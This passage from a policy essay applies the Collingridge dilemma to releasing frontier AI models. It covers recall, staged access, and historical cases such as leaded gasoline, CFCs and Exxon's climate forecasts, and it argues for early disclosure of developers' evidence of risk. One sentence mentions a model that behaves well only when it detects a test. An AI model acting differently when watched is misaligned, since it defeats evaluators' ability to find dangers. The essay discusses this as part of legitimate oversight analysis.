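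Recall works only if the developer notices the harm in time. If monitoring catches a fraction q of harmful models in time, and the rest cause the full loss of 30, the release is worth 10 − 40p + 25pq. At p = 0.2 that is 2 + 5q, which is better than waiting only if q is more than 0.88. A developer that misses one harmful model in four therefore does better to wait, even if it can switch the model off. But tests before release can also miss a danger, and the value of 6.4 for waiting holds only if they never do.

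Collingridge would not have accepted this calculation as a defence of his theory, because it assigns a probability to harm, and he denied that people could do this for a new technology. But it leads to much the same recommendation as his theory, which makes the recommendation more credible, because people who disagree with him about probability can still accept it. How much option value matters varies, however. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

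### How much corrigibility to buy

In the table, a release with recall always beats an irreversible one, but only because the ability to recall the model costs nothing. Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that corrigibility does cost something, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without making predictions. A developer would have to predict what monitoring will cost, how much damage an error will do and how long correction will take. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for pollution that nobody had foreseen. Croy finds it ironic that the cost of corrigibility is hardest to estimate early in a technology's development, when Collingridge thought corrigibility was most useful.

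Croy adds that the mistakes may be rare or trivial, so knowing that some will happen is not enough to justify an expensive system for correcting them.

The example shows that he has a point. Suppose the ability to recall the model costs c, whether or not anyone uses it. The release is now worth 10 − c − 15p. It is better than an irreversible release if c is less than 25p, and better than waiting if c is less than 2 − 7p. The developer should pay for recall only if both are true, so the most it should pay is the smaller of the two amounts:

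| Probability of harm | Most that recall is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.0625 | about 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.286 or more | nothing |

The ability to recall a technology is worth most when the probability of harm, p, is neither very low nor high. If harm is very unlikely, the developer will seldom need to recall anything, and if harm is likely, the developer would do better to wait. A developer that knows nothing about p therefore cannot tell how much to spend on making recall possible.

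But the developer may not need a precise estimate of p. If it knows only that p is between 0.02 and 0.2, recall is worth buying at any price below 0.5 and not worth buying at any price above 1.56. It needs a better estimate only if the price is between those figures. The best reply to Croy is that developers can make many decisions even when their estimate of the probability spans a tenfold range.

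Such a range can come from experience with other technologies. Genus and Stirling note that people who know little about a technology may still know enough about similar decisions to avoid big mistakes. A planner who knows how often large, slow projects have gone wrong has some basis for a rough estimate.

Collingridge replied differently, arguing that people can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This is partly right. An engineer can measure how long it takes to shut down a model without knowing what harm it might do, and can therefore say which of two designs is easier to correct. But Croy is right that this doesn't show how much more the more correctable design is worth, because that depends on the harm.

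Croy also criticises the advice to keep options open. He argues that counting options is pointless because every decision closes some and opens others. People also need some foresight to tell which options they will want. He proposes the more modest rule that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible. When people know almost nothing, they have no reason to commit to only one alternative, so they should try a variety. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the best.

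This amendment requires much less prediction than Collingridge's own rule and is probably the better guide. But it leaves out the need for somebody to keep the corrigible alternative in working order. An alternative that exists only in a laboratory will not help much once everyone depends on its competitor.

### New technologies and urgent problems

Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, worry that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might lead people to stop developing new technologies altogether. Almost any important technology changes something permanently, so a strict rule against irreversible decisions would forbid many good ones. In the worked example, it would forbid an irreversible release even when the chance of harm was one in a thousand. Refusing a new technology can also leave people dependent on an old one that is no easier to correct. This is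 a good reason to treat corrigibility as one advantage to weigh against others, as Croy does, and not as a condition every technology must meet.

Genus and Stirling raise the opposite problem, that small steps may be too slow for urgent, large-scale changes such as those needed to deal with climate change. They suggest that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains. The OECD similarly points out that waiting to control global warming avoids spending money that may be impossible to recover, but risks warming that may be impossible to reverse.

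If waiting were urgent enough to matter, because people would die without a treatment the model could help find, the benefit of a safe model after the wait might fall from 8 to 5. Waiting would then be worth 5 − 5p, and it would beat an irreversible release only if p were above about 0.14, instead of 0.0625. Urgency therefore justifies more risk, up to a limit, and makes a release that the developer can recall more attractive than a long wait.

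### A correctable AI release

To follow this advice, a developer could release a model in stages, keep the weights on its own computers and make sure users have something to fall back on.

With staged access, the developer gives the model to a small group, looks for problems and then admits more people. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in every 10,000. If 1,000 people use it, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them will be seriously harmed. With 10,000 users the chance is 63%, and with 30,000 it is 95%. A developer that stopped at 30,000 would expect about three serious cases, whereas an immediate release to 100 million people would lead to about 10,000.

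The early stages will miss some dangers. Criminals may not be among the first users, and some harms appear only when millions of people rely on the same model. Others, such as the gradual loss of a skill, take time to appear, so the developer would need to make each stage large enough and long enough to detect them.

Staged access is also an experiment on the people who take part. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* compares new technologies with medical experiments, in which researchers must tell volunteers about the risks, including what nobody yet knows, and get their agreement. A developer could do this for its first users but not for everyone they might affect, which is a reason to keep the first stages small.

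A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can recall the model, but the recall will not remove faulty code that the model has already written for thousands of businesses. Developers can reduce the cost of correcting that code by keeping records that let customers find and check it. Recall also depends on good security, because a developer cannot recall a model once someone has stolen its weights.

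Working substitutes make it tolerable to use that ability. The developer can keep an older, better-understood version running, and customers can keep a second supplier or staff who know how to do the work. In 1996, Croy made a similar argument about computers in schools, preferring systems that helped teachers make decisions to systems that replaced them, partly because teachers could adapt when something unexpected happened. AI has become far more adaptable since then, but a school may still have to put up with a faulty essay-marking system if it no longer has teachers who can mark essays. An organisation could check its substitutes by occasionally switching the AI off for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

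All these precautions cost the developer money, but much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. Suppose the developer would bear only 10 of the 30 lost if the model proved harmful. An irreversible release is then worth 10 − 20p to the developer. At p = 0.1 that is 8, compared with 7.2 for waiting, so the developer would release the model at once. For society as a whole, the release is worth only 6, so waiting would be better. Croy counts the rush to be first in the market among the cases where it can be reasonable to proceed less flexibly, but the public has grounds to disagree even if this is reasonable for the company.

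## What past technologies show about early warning and late control

Collingridge based his dilemma mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the car. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, later compared a wider range of dangers. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argues that a technology's age is only a rough guide to whether people can control it, because knowledge and control vary separately. He defines knowledge as understanding what the risks are, which activities affect them and how. Control takes technical skill, capable administrators, legal authority and political support. A society short of either knowledge or control may have enough of the other to manage the risks.

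### Risks that societies managed well

Many new technologies cause harm in ways we already understand. When engineers design a new engine, nobody may know how many people will buy it, but a chemist can measure its exhaust, and doctors may already know what those gases do to the lungs. As Parson remarks, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Writing around 2016, he counts most of the big environmental and safety successes of the previous forty years as cases of this kind.

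Those successes usually came late. People who wanted controls tended to fail on their first attempt or two, but the delay helped them in some ways. As a source of pollution grew, its harm became harder to dismiss as trivial, and engineers had time to show that a cleaner design would work at a moderate price. So although growth entrenches a technology, as Collingridge argued, it also strengthens the case for regulating it. The stronger case helps only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

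Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded in a different way. Nobody can calculate every route to a reactor accident or a plane crash, because the systems are complex and disasters are rare. But a few expert organisations run these systems, almost everyone agrees that accidents must not happen, and engineers can add several layers of backup. This lets the organisations build precautions into their equipment and daily routines.

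Parson's favorable verdict on nuclear power is surprising because Collingridge considered it one of the worst cases of his dilemma. Parson supports the verdict by comparing deaths. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will kill roughly 4,000 more through cancer, by the United Nations estimate he uses. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone, slightly more than three times the Chernobyl total. But Collingridge was also concerned with the consequences of being stuck with the wrong plant, and a country can regret building reactors even if it runs them safely. Parson also excludes nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons from what he counts as a success.

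His last group of successes involves dangers from scientific research itself. Biologists worried about splicing genes and later about making deadly flu viruses spread more easily, and a few physicists asked whether a particle collider could set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Experts could not agree on whether these dangers existed. But researchers form small communities and often depend on public money, so funders could pause the work while they investigated the dangers.

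### Risks that were harder to manage

Regulators had more trouble when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm. Cars had been on the road for half a century before Arie Haagen-Smit explained in the 1950s how their exhaust produced the smog over Los Angeles. By the time scientists make such a discovery, whole industries may depend on the product. Honest scientific doubts about the finding then get mixed up with objections from people who stand to lose money, and the government may need new laws before it can respond. Parson expects a newly discovered mechanism of harm to be a better predictor of delay than a new technology.

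Other risks depend mostly on how people respond to a technology. For example, when cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper, so people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving. Similarly, a smartphone can distract a driver but is harmless when a passenger uses it. To prevent these harms, a government has to regulate millions of users instead of a few manufacturers. Such rules are harder to enforce and interfere more with people's freedom.

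Parson's hardest cases are technologies that nobody can define well, including AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and cloning. People have given each name to a changing collection of techniques and then argued about the name. A law about "AI" might cover a harmless spam filter and miss a dangerous program that its maker calls something else. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research defined what was banned so poorly that scientists easily worked around the restrictions.

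This description still fits AI as a whole but fits frontier models less well. A handful of companies make them, using enormous amounts of computing power, so a legislature can say fairly precisely which models it means. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But such boundaries go out of date. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then about two years later a developer could match a model at that threshold with a tenth of the computation (3^2.1 ≈ 10), which is well under the limit.

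Frontier AI also shares features with several of Parson's groups, depending on its stage. During training it resembles dangerous research, because a few expert teams work in a few large facilities. After release, much of its effect depends on what hundreds of millions of people do with it. Some of its harms are familiar, such as helping criminals write computer viruses, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is a new problem. On Parson's reasoning, control should be easiest before release. But companies fund most of this research themselves, so governments can't stop it by withholding grants and would need legal powers.

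### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and they did. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

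The missing condition was knowledge. The scientists doing the experiments were the first to suspect a danger, and they made their suspicion public before they knew whether it was right. Control came almost at once because few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone yet made money from it. Of the four cases here, this one comes closest to showing that early disclosure can be a way out of the dilemma.

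The process was not especially democratic, though, because scientists decided what to disclose and largely wrote their own rules. The public had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months from the summer of 1976 while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. People without scientific training could reach a workable decision once they had the evidence and the authority to act on it.

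No engineered epidemic followed, but Parson warns that this may reflect either good management or luck after taking a dangerous step. If the research had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through the fifty years from 1976 to 2026 without one would still have been 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even at 5% a year, it would have been nearly 8%. So the clean record rules out only very large risks. Biologists have since learned that such bacteria survive poorly outside the laboratory, which is a better reason for confidence.

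The same caution applies to nuclear power, although its operators have had many small failures to learn from. Nobody can collect a record of earlier disasters for a danger that could end civilisation.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as safe refrigerants because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, foams and solvents. In 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so each atom can destroy many ozone molecules. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts that a year later another scientist, Ramanathan, warned that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases.

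For more than forty years, then, knowledge was the missing condition. No company was hiding the answer, so a disclosure rule could not have revealed it. The warning eventually appeared in a scientific journal that anyone could read.

The response was quick in some places and slow in others. Consumers boycotted aerosols, and *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology from the University of Leicester, dates the US ban on CFC propellants to 1978. The European Community adopted only a voluntary limit on production in 1979. Aerosol makers could easily switch to other propellants, but refrigerators and air conditioners had no ready substitute for CFCs. The United Nations Environment Programme set up a group to draft a treaty in 1981. In March 1985, twenty nations signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut production.

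Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments now had visible damage to respond to. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, came to support international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1989, ministers meeting in Brussels accepted that production had to stop completely.

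Between 1974 and 1987, the main obstacle to controlling CFCs was a lack of power, because governments had no international agreement or affordable substitutes. Real doubts about the science also slowed them down. Governments did not always need proof, though. The United States banned CFC propellants on the strength of a theory, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. The eventual success was partly luck. Joe Farman, who led the Antarctic measurements, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". If the ozone loss had been slower or harder to see, the negotiations might have taken much longer.

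### Leaded gasoline

Everyone involved with leaded gasoline knew that lead was a poison. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites too early and wastes power. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes the warnings that scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale sent to the company before sales began. When the US Public Health Service also asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied in December 1922 that GM had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel went on sale two months later.

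In October 1924, workers making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. Seven others had already died at GM and DuPont plants, but according to Kovarik, nobody outside the companies had understood the connection. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline.

The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 to settle the matter. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The companies mainly argued that they had no alternative, but GM had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and Midgley had called it "the fuel of the future" in an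 internal memo. He had also calculated in 1923 that leaded gasoline could earn about $36 million a year.

After the conference, a committee of medical experts had a few months to report. It relied on a study of 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure and wider use might prove more dangerous, and it urged the government to keep investigating, which the government did not do. According to Needleman and Gee, the companies that profited from the additive paid for all the research on it for the next forty years.

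Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, believed that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and he pointed to the lead he had found in farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. Patterson had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while working out the age of the Earth, and he found that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their preindustrial ancestors.

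Even then, control took another decade and came partly for a different reason. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants. Carmakers chose to meet the requirement with catalytic converters, which do not work with leaded fuel. GM, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, now wanted unleaded gasoline. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline. A court blocked the order the next year, but the full appeals court reversed that ruling in 1976 and held that the agency could act before it had proof of actual harm.

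Between 1970 and 1986, the lead content of American gasoline fell by more than 98%. Kovarik reports that the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, did not stop until 2021 (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021).

In 1925 both knowledge of leaded gasoline and control over it were weak. Nobody had measured the effects of years of low exposure, and the Public Health Service could recommend a limit but could not ban the fuel. The ignorance lasted for forty years, largely because the industry controlled the research. This complicates Parson's view that knowledge and control vary separately, since the industry's power over the fuel also let it decide how much anyone learned about it.

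### Oil companies and global warming

For fossil fuels, a company's private forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by staff of Exxon and, after a merger, ExxonMobil. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003 contained testable temperature forecasts, sixteen in total.

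Supran and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the warming it predicted matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Ten of the sixteen forecasts (63%) were accurate. Some of the sixteen were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of twelve (83%) were accurate. When the researchers corrected for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases, the result was 75% on either count. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists did.

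The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The models that Exxon's scientists built or ran averaged 72% for warming over time. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66% on the same measure.

Yet the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote publicly in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". Supran and colleagues are not neutral, since two of the three have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against investing in them. But they disclose this, and anyone can repeat their comparison of the forecasts with the temperature record.

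Scientists outside Exxon also knew about the harm, however. Parson points out that scientists had understood the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed its likely importance decades before politicians took it up. Exxon's most accurate forecast of warming over time, with a skill score of 99%, appeared in a paper that one of its scientists published with an academic in 1985. If the company had released its memos at the time, climate scientists would have learned little from them. Voters might have learned more, because an oil company has no reason to exaggerate the harm that oil does. Releasing the memos would also have made it much harder for the company to claim later that nobody could have known.

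Governments agreed on the first binding national limits on emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, twenty years after the earliest of the Exxon memos, and global emissions have risen since. Governments lacked the power to control emissions because almost every household and business depended on fossil fuels, and the companies that sold those fuels used their influence to preserve that dependence.

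### Which condition was missing

| Case | Credible warning | First lasting rules | Delay | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976, US research guidelines | 2 years | Knowledge |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, US aerosol ban; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4 and 13 years | Knowledge until 1974, then mostly power |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1976, US limits upheld in court | 54 years | Power, which also held back knowledge |
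| Fossil fuels | 1977 or earlier | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | At least 20 years | Power |

The delay was shortest where scientists knew least about the danger and longest for a poison known since Roman times. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they count against the idea that control follows once people have enough evidence. A larger collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), points the same way. Its fourteen histories include asbestos and the collapse of fisheries. For each one, as *Twelve late lessons* explains, the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. Some of the harms were impossible to foresee, but in other cases regulators ignored warnings that were "loud and late". The report's preface, quoted in the agency's later *Science for precautionary decision-making*, concludes that a lack of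 political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

Disclosure would still have made a difference in some of these cases, most clearly with leaded gasoline. In May 1925 the fuel had been on sale for a little over two years, several governments had banned it, and the Surgeon General was looking for a reason to choose one way or the other. GM's research on alcohol would have undermined the industry's main argument before he made that choice. Even so, the memos might not have been enough. A US Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference had already noted that two dozen other countries routinely used alcohol blends. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead, told the conference that better additives must exist, but the companies had far more money and influence than she did.

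Private evidence seems most useful when outsiders cannot get it any other way. University scientists could build climate models as good as Exxon's, but they could not inspect GM's files or the factories where its workers were dying. AI developers' internal evidence of risk is closer to the GM case, because outside researchers cannot test unreleased models or search developers' incident records. If that evidence shows a danger that nobody outside suspects, disclosing it early could save years.

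The later history of lead and the whole history of climate policy show the limits of that benefit. Patterson published in 1965 and testified to the Senate in 1966, but removing lead from gasoline still required a new law, a change in GM's interests and a court victory. Governments have had good public forecasts of the effects of fossil fuels for decades. More disclosure would mainly have helped the people who were already trying to use those forecasts.

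### How selective the cases are

All the cases in the European Environment Agency's first collection were false negatives, meaning that a warning was right and nobody acted on it in time, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. This seriously limits the collection as evidence. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but found none suitable. They also tried to limit hindsight by asking authors to judge each decision by the "spirit of the times", as edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That makes the individual judgments fairer but doesn't correct the choice of cases.

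A list of ignored warnings that came true doesn't show how often warnings come true. Suppose scientists raise 200 alarms and 20 are right. A historian who studies only those 20 will correctly conclude that governments should have listened to each one. But a government that acted on all 200 would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Whether acting on every alarm was a good policy would depend on how much harm the 20 disasters would have done and how much harm and expense the response to the 180 false alarms would have caused.

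For the agency's second collection, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature to see whether it was a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the feared harm was not real. Only four qualified: a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation or cases in which avoiding one risk had created another.

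The researchers conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. This is too strong, because the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If about 29 of the alarms were real and four were false, 12% of the settled cases were false alarms. If all of the roughly 29 unsettled cases also proved false, the share would be 53% of all the alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling some risks real when nobody had shown any harm. In his view, the researchers sometimes treated deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and statistical associations as causes. Their method could therefore have hidden false alarms.

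Parson's own groups have a similar weakness, because he sorted the cases after seeing how they had turned out. He doesn't claim that the groups are complete or sharply separated, and they are more useful for suggesting where trouble may arise than for predicting it.

False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them died from side effects of the vaccine.

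## Objections to the dilemma's picture of technology

Parson objects to Collingridge on historical grounds, finding that societies have managed many risks fairly well. Other critics think Collingridge misunderstood what a technology is or what it means to control one. Their objections matter for disclosure because giving outsiders evidence helps only if they can influence the technology and evidence is what they lack.

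### Control from the outside

Collingridge's account assumes that whoever controls a technology is separate from it. Genus and Stirling report that Johnston criticised this view in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984, reading Collingridge as an "externalist" who separated technology too sharply from society. Collingridge replied in the same journal a year later that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well".

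In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt compare the external view to an engineer's view of a machine tool. The engineer watches how the machine moves, predicts what it will do next and adjusts it from the outside. Liebert and Schmidt contrast this control with "shaping", in which researchers and many others influence a technology from within, without a central authority directing them.

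Kiran (2011), in *Responsible design*, argues that technology and society define each other. For example, when a member of Parliament asked for tarred roads in 1908, he was helping to decide what a car would be, because a fast car is of little use on a dirt track. Speed limits, driving tests and filling stations, none of which carmakers designed, also shaped the car.

The practical side of the argument comes from a Dutch project on telecare, which lets patients receive care at home through communication technology. Kiran (2012), in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, warns against expecting designers to settle ethical questions in advance through technical requirements. For example, designers might protect privacy by making a camera work only during calls, but a patient who is afraid of falling may want it on all night. Kiran recommends letting patients and staff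 decide how to use the equipment.

Collingridge's reply to Johnston is brief but fair. Most of the causes of rigidity he identified are social, including investment, habit, secrecy and overconfident experts. The critics are right that his famous sentence leaves out the people who shape a technology from within, but including them doesn't remove the difficulty. They too have to make choices before they know the effects, and some of those choices are hard to undo. For example, a nurse can change how her ward uses a telecare system, but she can't bring back the home visits that the hospital stopped funding.

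The objection therefore narrows the dilemma, which applies with less force to anything that users can adapt for themselves, and others besides governments can exercise control. For AI, this means that a frontier developer's employees and business customers can sometimes act on evidence of danger before a legislature does. It also means that the developer will not have all the evidence. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, observes that a new technology's consequences may be known "only by those closely involved in development work", but adds that developers and policymakers each lack information that the other has. For example, a developer can report how a model performed in tests, but a hospital may be the first to notice that doctors have stopped checking the model's answers.

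### Shaping a technology while people develop it

If control from outside comes too late, people could try to influence a technology while its designers are still making choices. Dutch researchers developed a method for this in the 1980s, called constructive technology assessment. Older forms of technology assessment produced a forecast for politicians, whereas in constructive assessment the assessors bring developers together with regulators, likely users and what its proponents call "third parties", such as insurers and campaign groups, whose support can make a product more credible. The assessors often write several scenarios of how the technology might develop and how each group might react. The participants discuss these scenarios, and the developers can then change the design while it is still cheap to do so.

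Responsible innovation has similar aims but covers research policy as a whole. The European Union made it a theme of Horizon 2020, its 2014–2020 research funding programme. In the version that Genus and Stirling describe, researchers explore possible effects without claiming to predict them, listen to the public and affected groups, examine their own purposes, and change direction in response to what they learn. Some supporters believe this approach overcomes the Collingridge dilemma.

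Liebert and Schmidt give a reason to think early assessment can achieve more than Collingridge expected. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate the purpose before anyone knows the consequences. For instance, they could ask whether a company should try to automate AI research without knowing whether it will succeed. But Liebert and Schmidt do not think the dilemma can be eliminated. People may agree on a good purpose and still get a harmful technology. Leaded gasoline was harmful, for example, though its inventors wanted engines that wasted less fuel.

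Genus and Stirling doubt that these methods have given the public much power. Organisers decide whom to invite, and the important commitments often come earlier and elsewhere. Participants then discuss how to carry out a project and seldom whether to choose a different one. European programmes have often started with a favoured technology and looked for problems it might solve. Constructive technology assessment and responsible innovation both deal mainly with scientists, funders, companies and officials, and less with ordinary citizens.

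These methods can reduce the knowledge problem, but they depend on what developers are willing to share and change. If a frontier developer held a workshop about a new model but kept its test results secret, participants could discuss only the dangers they already suspected. Early disclosure would make the workshop much more useful, and would itself be more useful because participants who learned of a danger could propose a change to the people able to make it.

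### Technologies that change people's values

Kudina and Verbeek (2019) argue in *Ethics from Within* that people design a technology according to the values they hold at the time, before they know its effects. They argue that by the time people learn the effects, using the technology may have changed the values by which they judge those effects. Kudina and Verbeek therefore dispute the assumption, shared by Collingridge and those who want better forecasts, that people who know a technology's effects can judge whether they are harmful.

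Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people gave new meanings to privacy while they argued about the device. Google Glass was a small computer worn like a pair of spectacles, with a camera and a display above one eye. Google began selling it to selected users in 2013. Many people worried that wearers could film them without their noticing, and some bars and restaurants banned it. Kudina and Verbeek recommend this kind of study as a modest form of anticipation, because researchers can observe values starting to change without having to predict where they will end up.

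Suppose that someone in 2013 had correctly predicted that a fifth of the people on any street would be wearing cameras by 2033. Most people in 2013 might have found that intolerable, but by 2033 most might hardly notice. Even with an accurate forecast, a legislature would still have had to decide which generation to listen to.

People's values have changed with technology before. In the early twentieth century, people in American cities generally expected to be able to walk in the street and blamed drivers who hit them. By the 1930s many blamed the pedestrian, partly because motor clubs had spent years ridiculing people who crossed in the wrong place as "jaywalkers". Technology can also make people care more about a value. In 1890, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, partly because of the spread of cameras that could take a picture in an instant.

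But some values hardly change. People have not come to accept lead poisoning in children, and a society used to explosions at chemical plants would still want fewer of them. Google Glass is a weak example of a technology overcoming older values. Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015, when many people still objected to secret filming, although its high price and lack of obvious uses probably contributed too.

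The argument adds another difficulty to the Collingridge dilemma without refuting it. How serious that difficulty is depends on the kind of harm. If a developer discloses that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, people will almost certainly still regard that as a danger in ten years. If it discloses that lonely users talk to its chatbot for five hours a day, people in ten years may not even agree on whether this is harmful.

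A developer should therefore publish what it measured separately from its judgment of whether the result is acceptable. People with different values can use the finding that users in the top 1% spent five hours a day with the model, but to accept a statement that "emotional reliance was within acceptable limits", they have to adopt the company's values or at least trust them. Researchers should also record what people think of a product before it becomes common. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether users came to accept it after learning more about it or just got used to it.

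### Knowledge by degrees

Croy argues that people can often make partial predictions before it is too late to act, an answer he calls "slipping between the horns" of the dilemma. How far prediction can go for a particular technology is, in his view, an empirical question.

Suppose two technologies, A and B, will each cause 100 units of harm unless someone changes them. Evidence about both builds up at the same rate, but B becomes entrenched faster. Changing either one is worthwhile when the expected harm avoided (the estimated chance of harm multiplied by 100) is greater than the cost of the change.

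| Year | Estimated chance of harm | Expected harm avoided | Cost of changing A | Cost of changing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 10 | 95% | 95 | 120 | 200 |

Croy is right about technologies like A. A government has good reason to act in year 2 and in year 5, long before it is sure of the danger, and if it waits until it is nearly certain, the change costs more than the harm. Collingridge is right about technologies like B. The evidence doesn't justify the cost in any year in the table, even though a change in year 0 would have prevented harm of 100 at a cost of 5.

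Collingridge would object that nobody can fill in the second column for a new technology. Croy accepts this where ignorance is nearly complete, but he thinks people know more than that about most technologies. A harder problem for his view is that people in year 2 don't know what a change will cost in year 5, so they may not realise that their opportunity is about to end.

This objection defeats the strict version of the dilemma, in which control always fails, but leaves a strong tendency for control to fail, which varies from one technology to another. It is also the objection that best supports early disclosure. Suppose that the company developing B already has in year 0 the evidence that the public will get in year 2. If the company disclosed it at once, a change costing 5 would avoid an expected harm of 10, so a government would have reason to act even though the evidence pointed to only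 a 10% chance of harm. If a rule let developers wait until they had confirmed a danger, they could disclose the information after the period when it was most valuable.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, draws almost the opposite lesson from the difficulty of prediction. Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should generally let people try new technologies without asking permission first. Unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later". He places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions in advance. He says this is a default, not an absolute rule, and accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary.

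Thierer regards the Collingridge dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, with early control as the implied solution. This misreads Collingridge, who distrusted forecasts as much as Thierer does and also wanted people to learn by trial and error. But Thierer expects that people will usually be able to adapt to problems or fix them once they appear, while Collingridge feared that the technology would by then be too entrenched. In defending permissionless innovation, Thierer therefore takes the knowledge problem seriously but assumes that the control problem is usually manageable.

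That assumption is often reasonable. If a new food-delivery app misleads its customers, a court can order refunds and a regulator can make the company change its screens. Precaution can also cause harm that is easy to overlook. Thierer's example, in his blog post *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to combat vitamin A deficiency. Opposition from activists and officials delayed the rice, and he argues that people suffered as a result.

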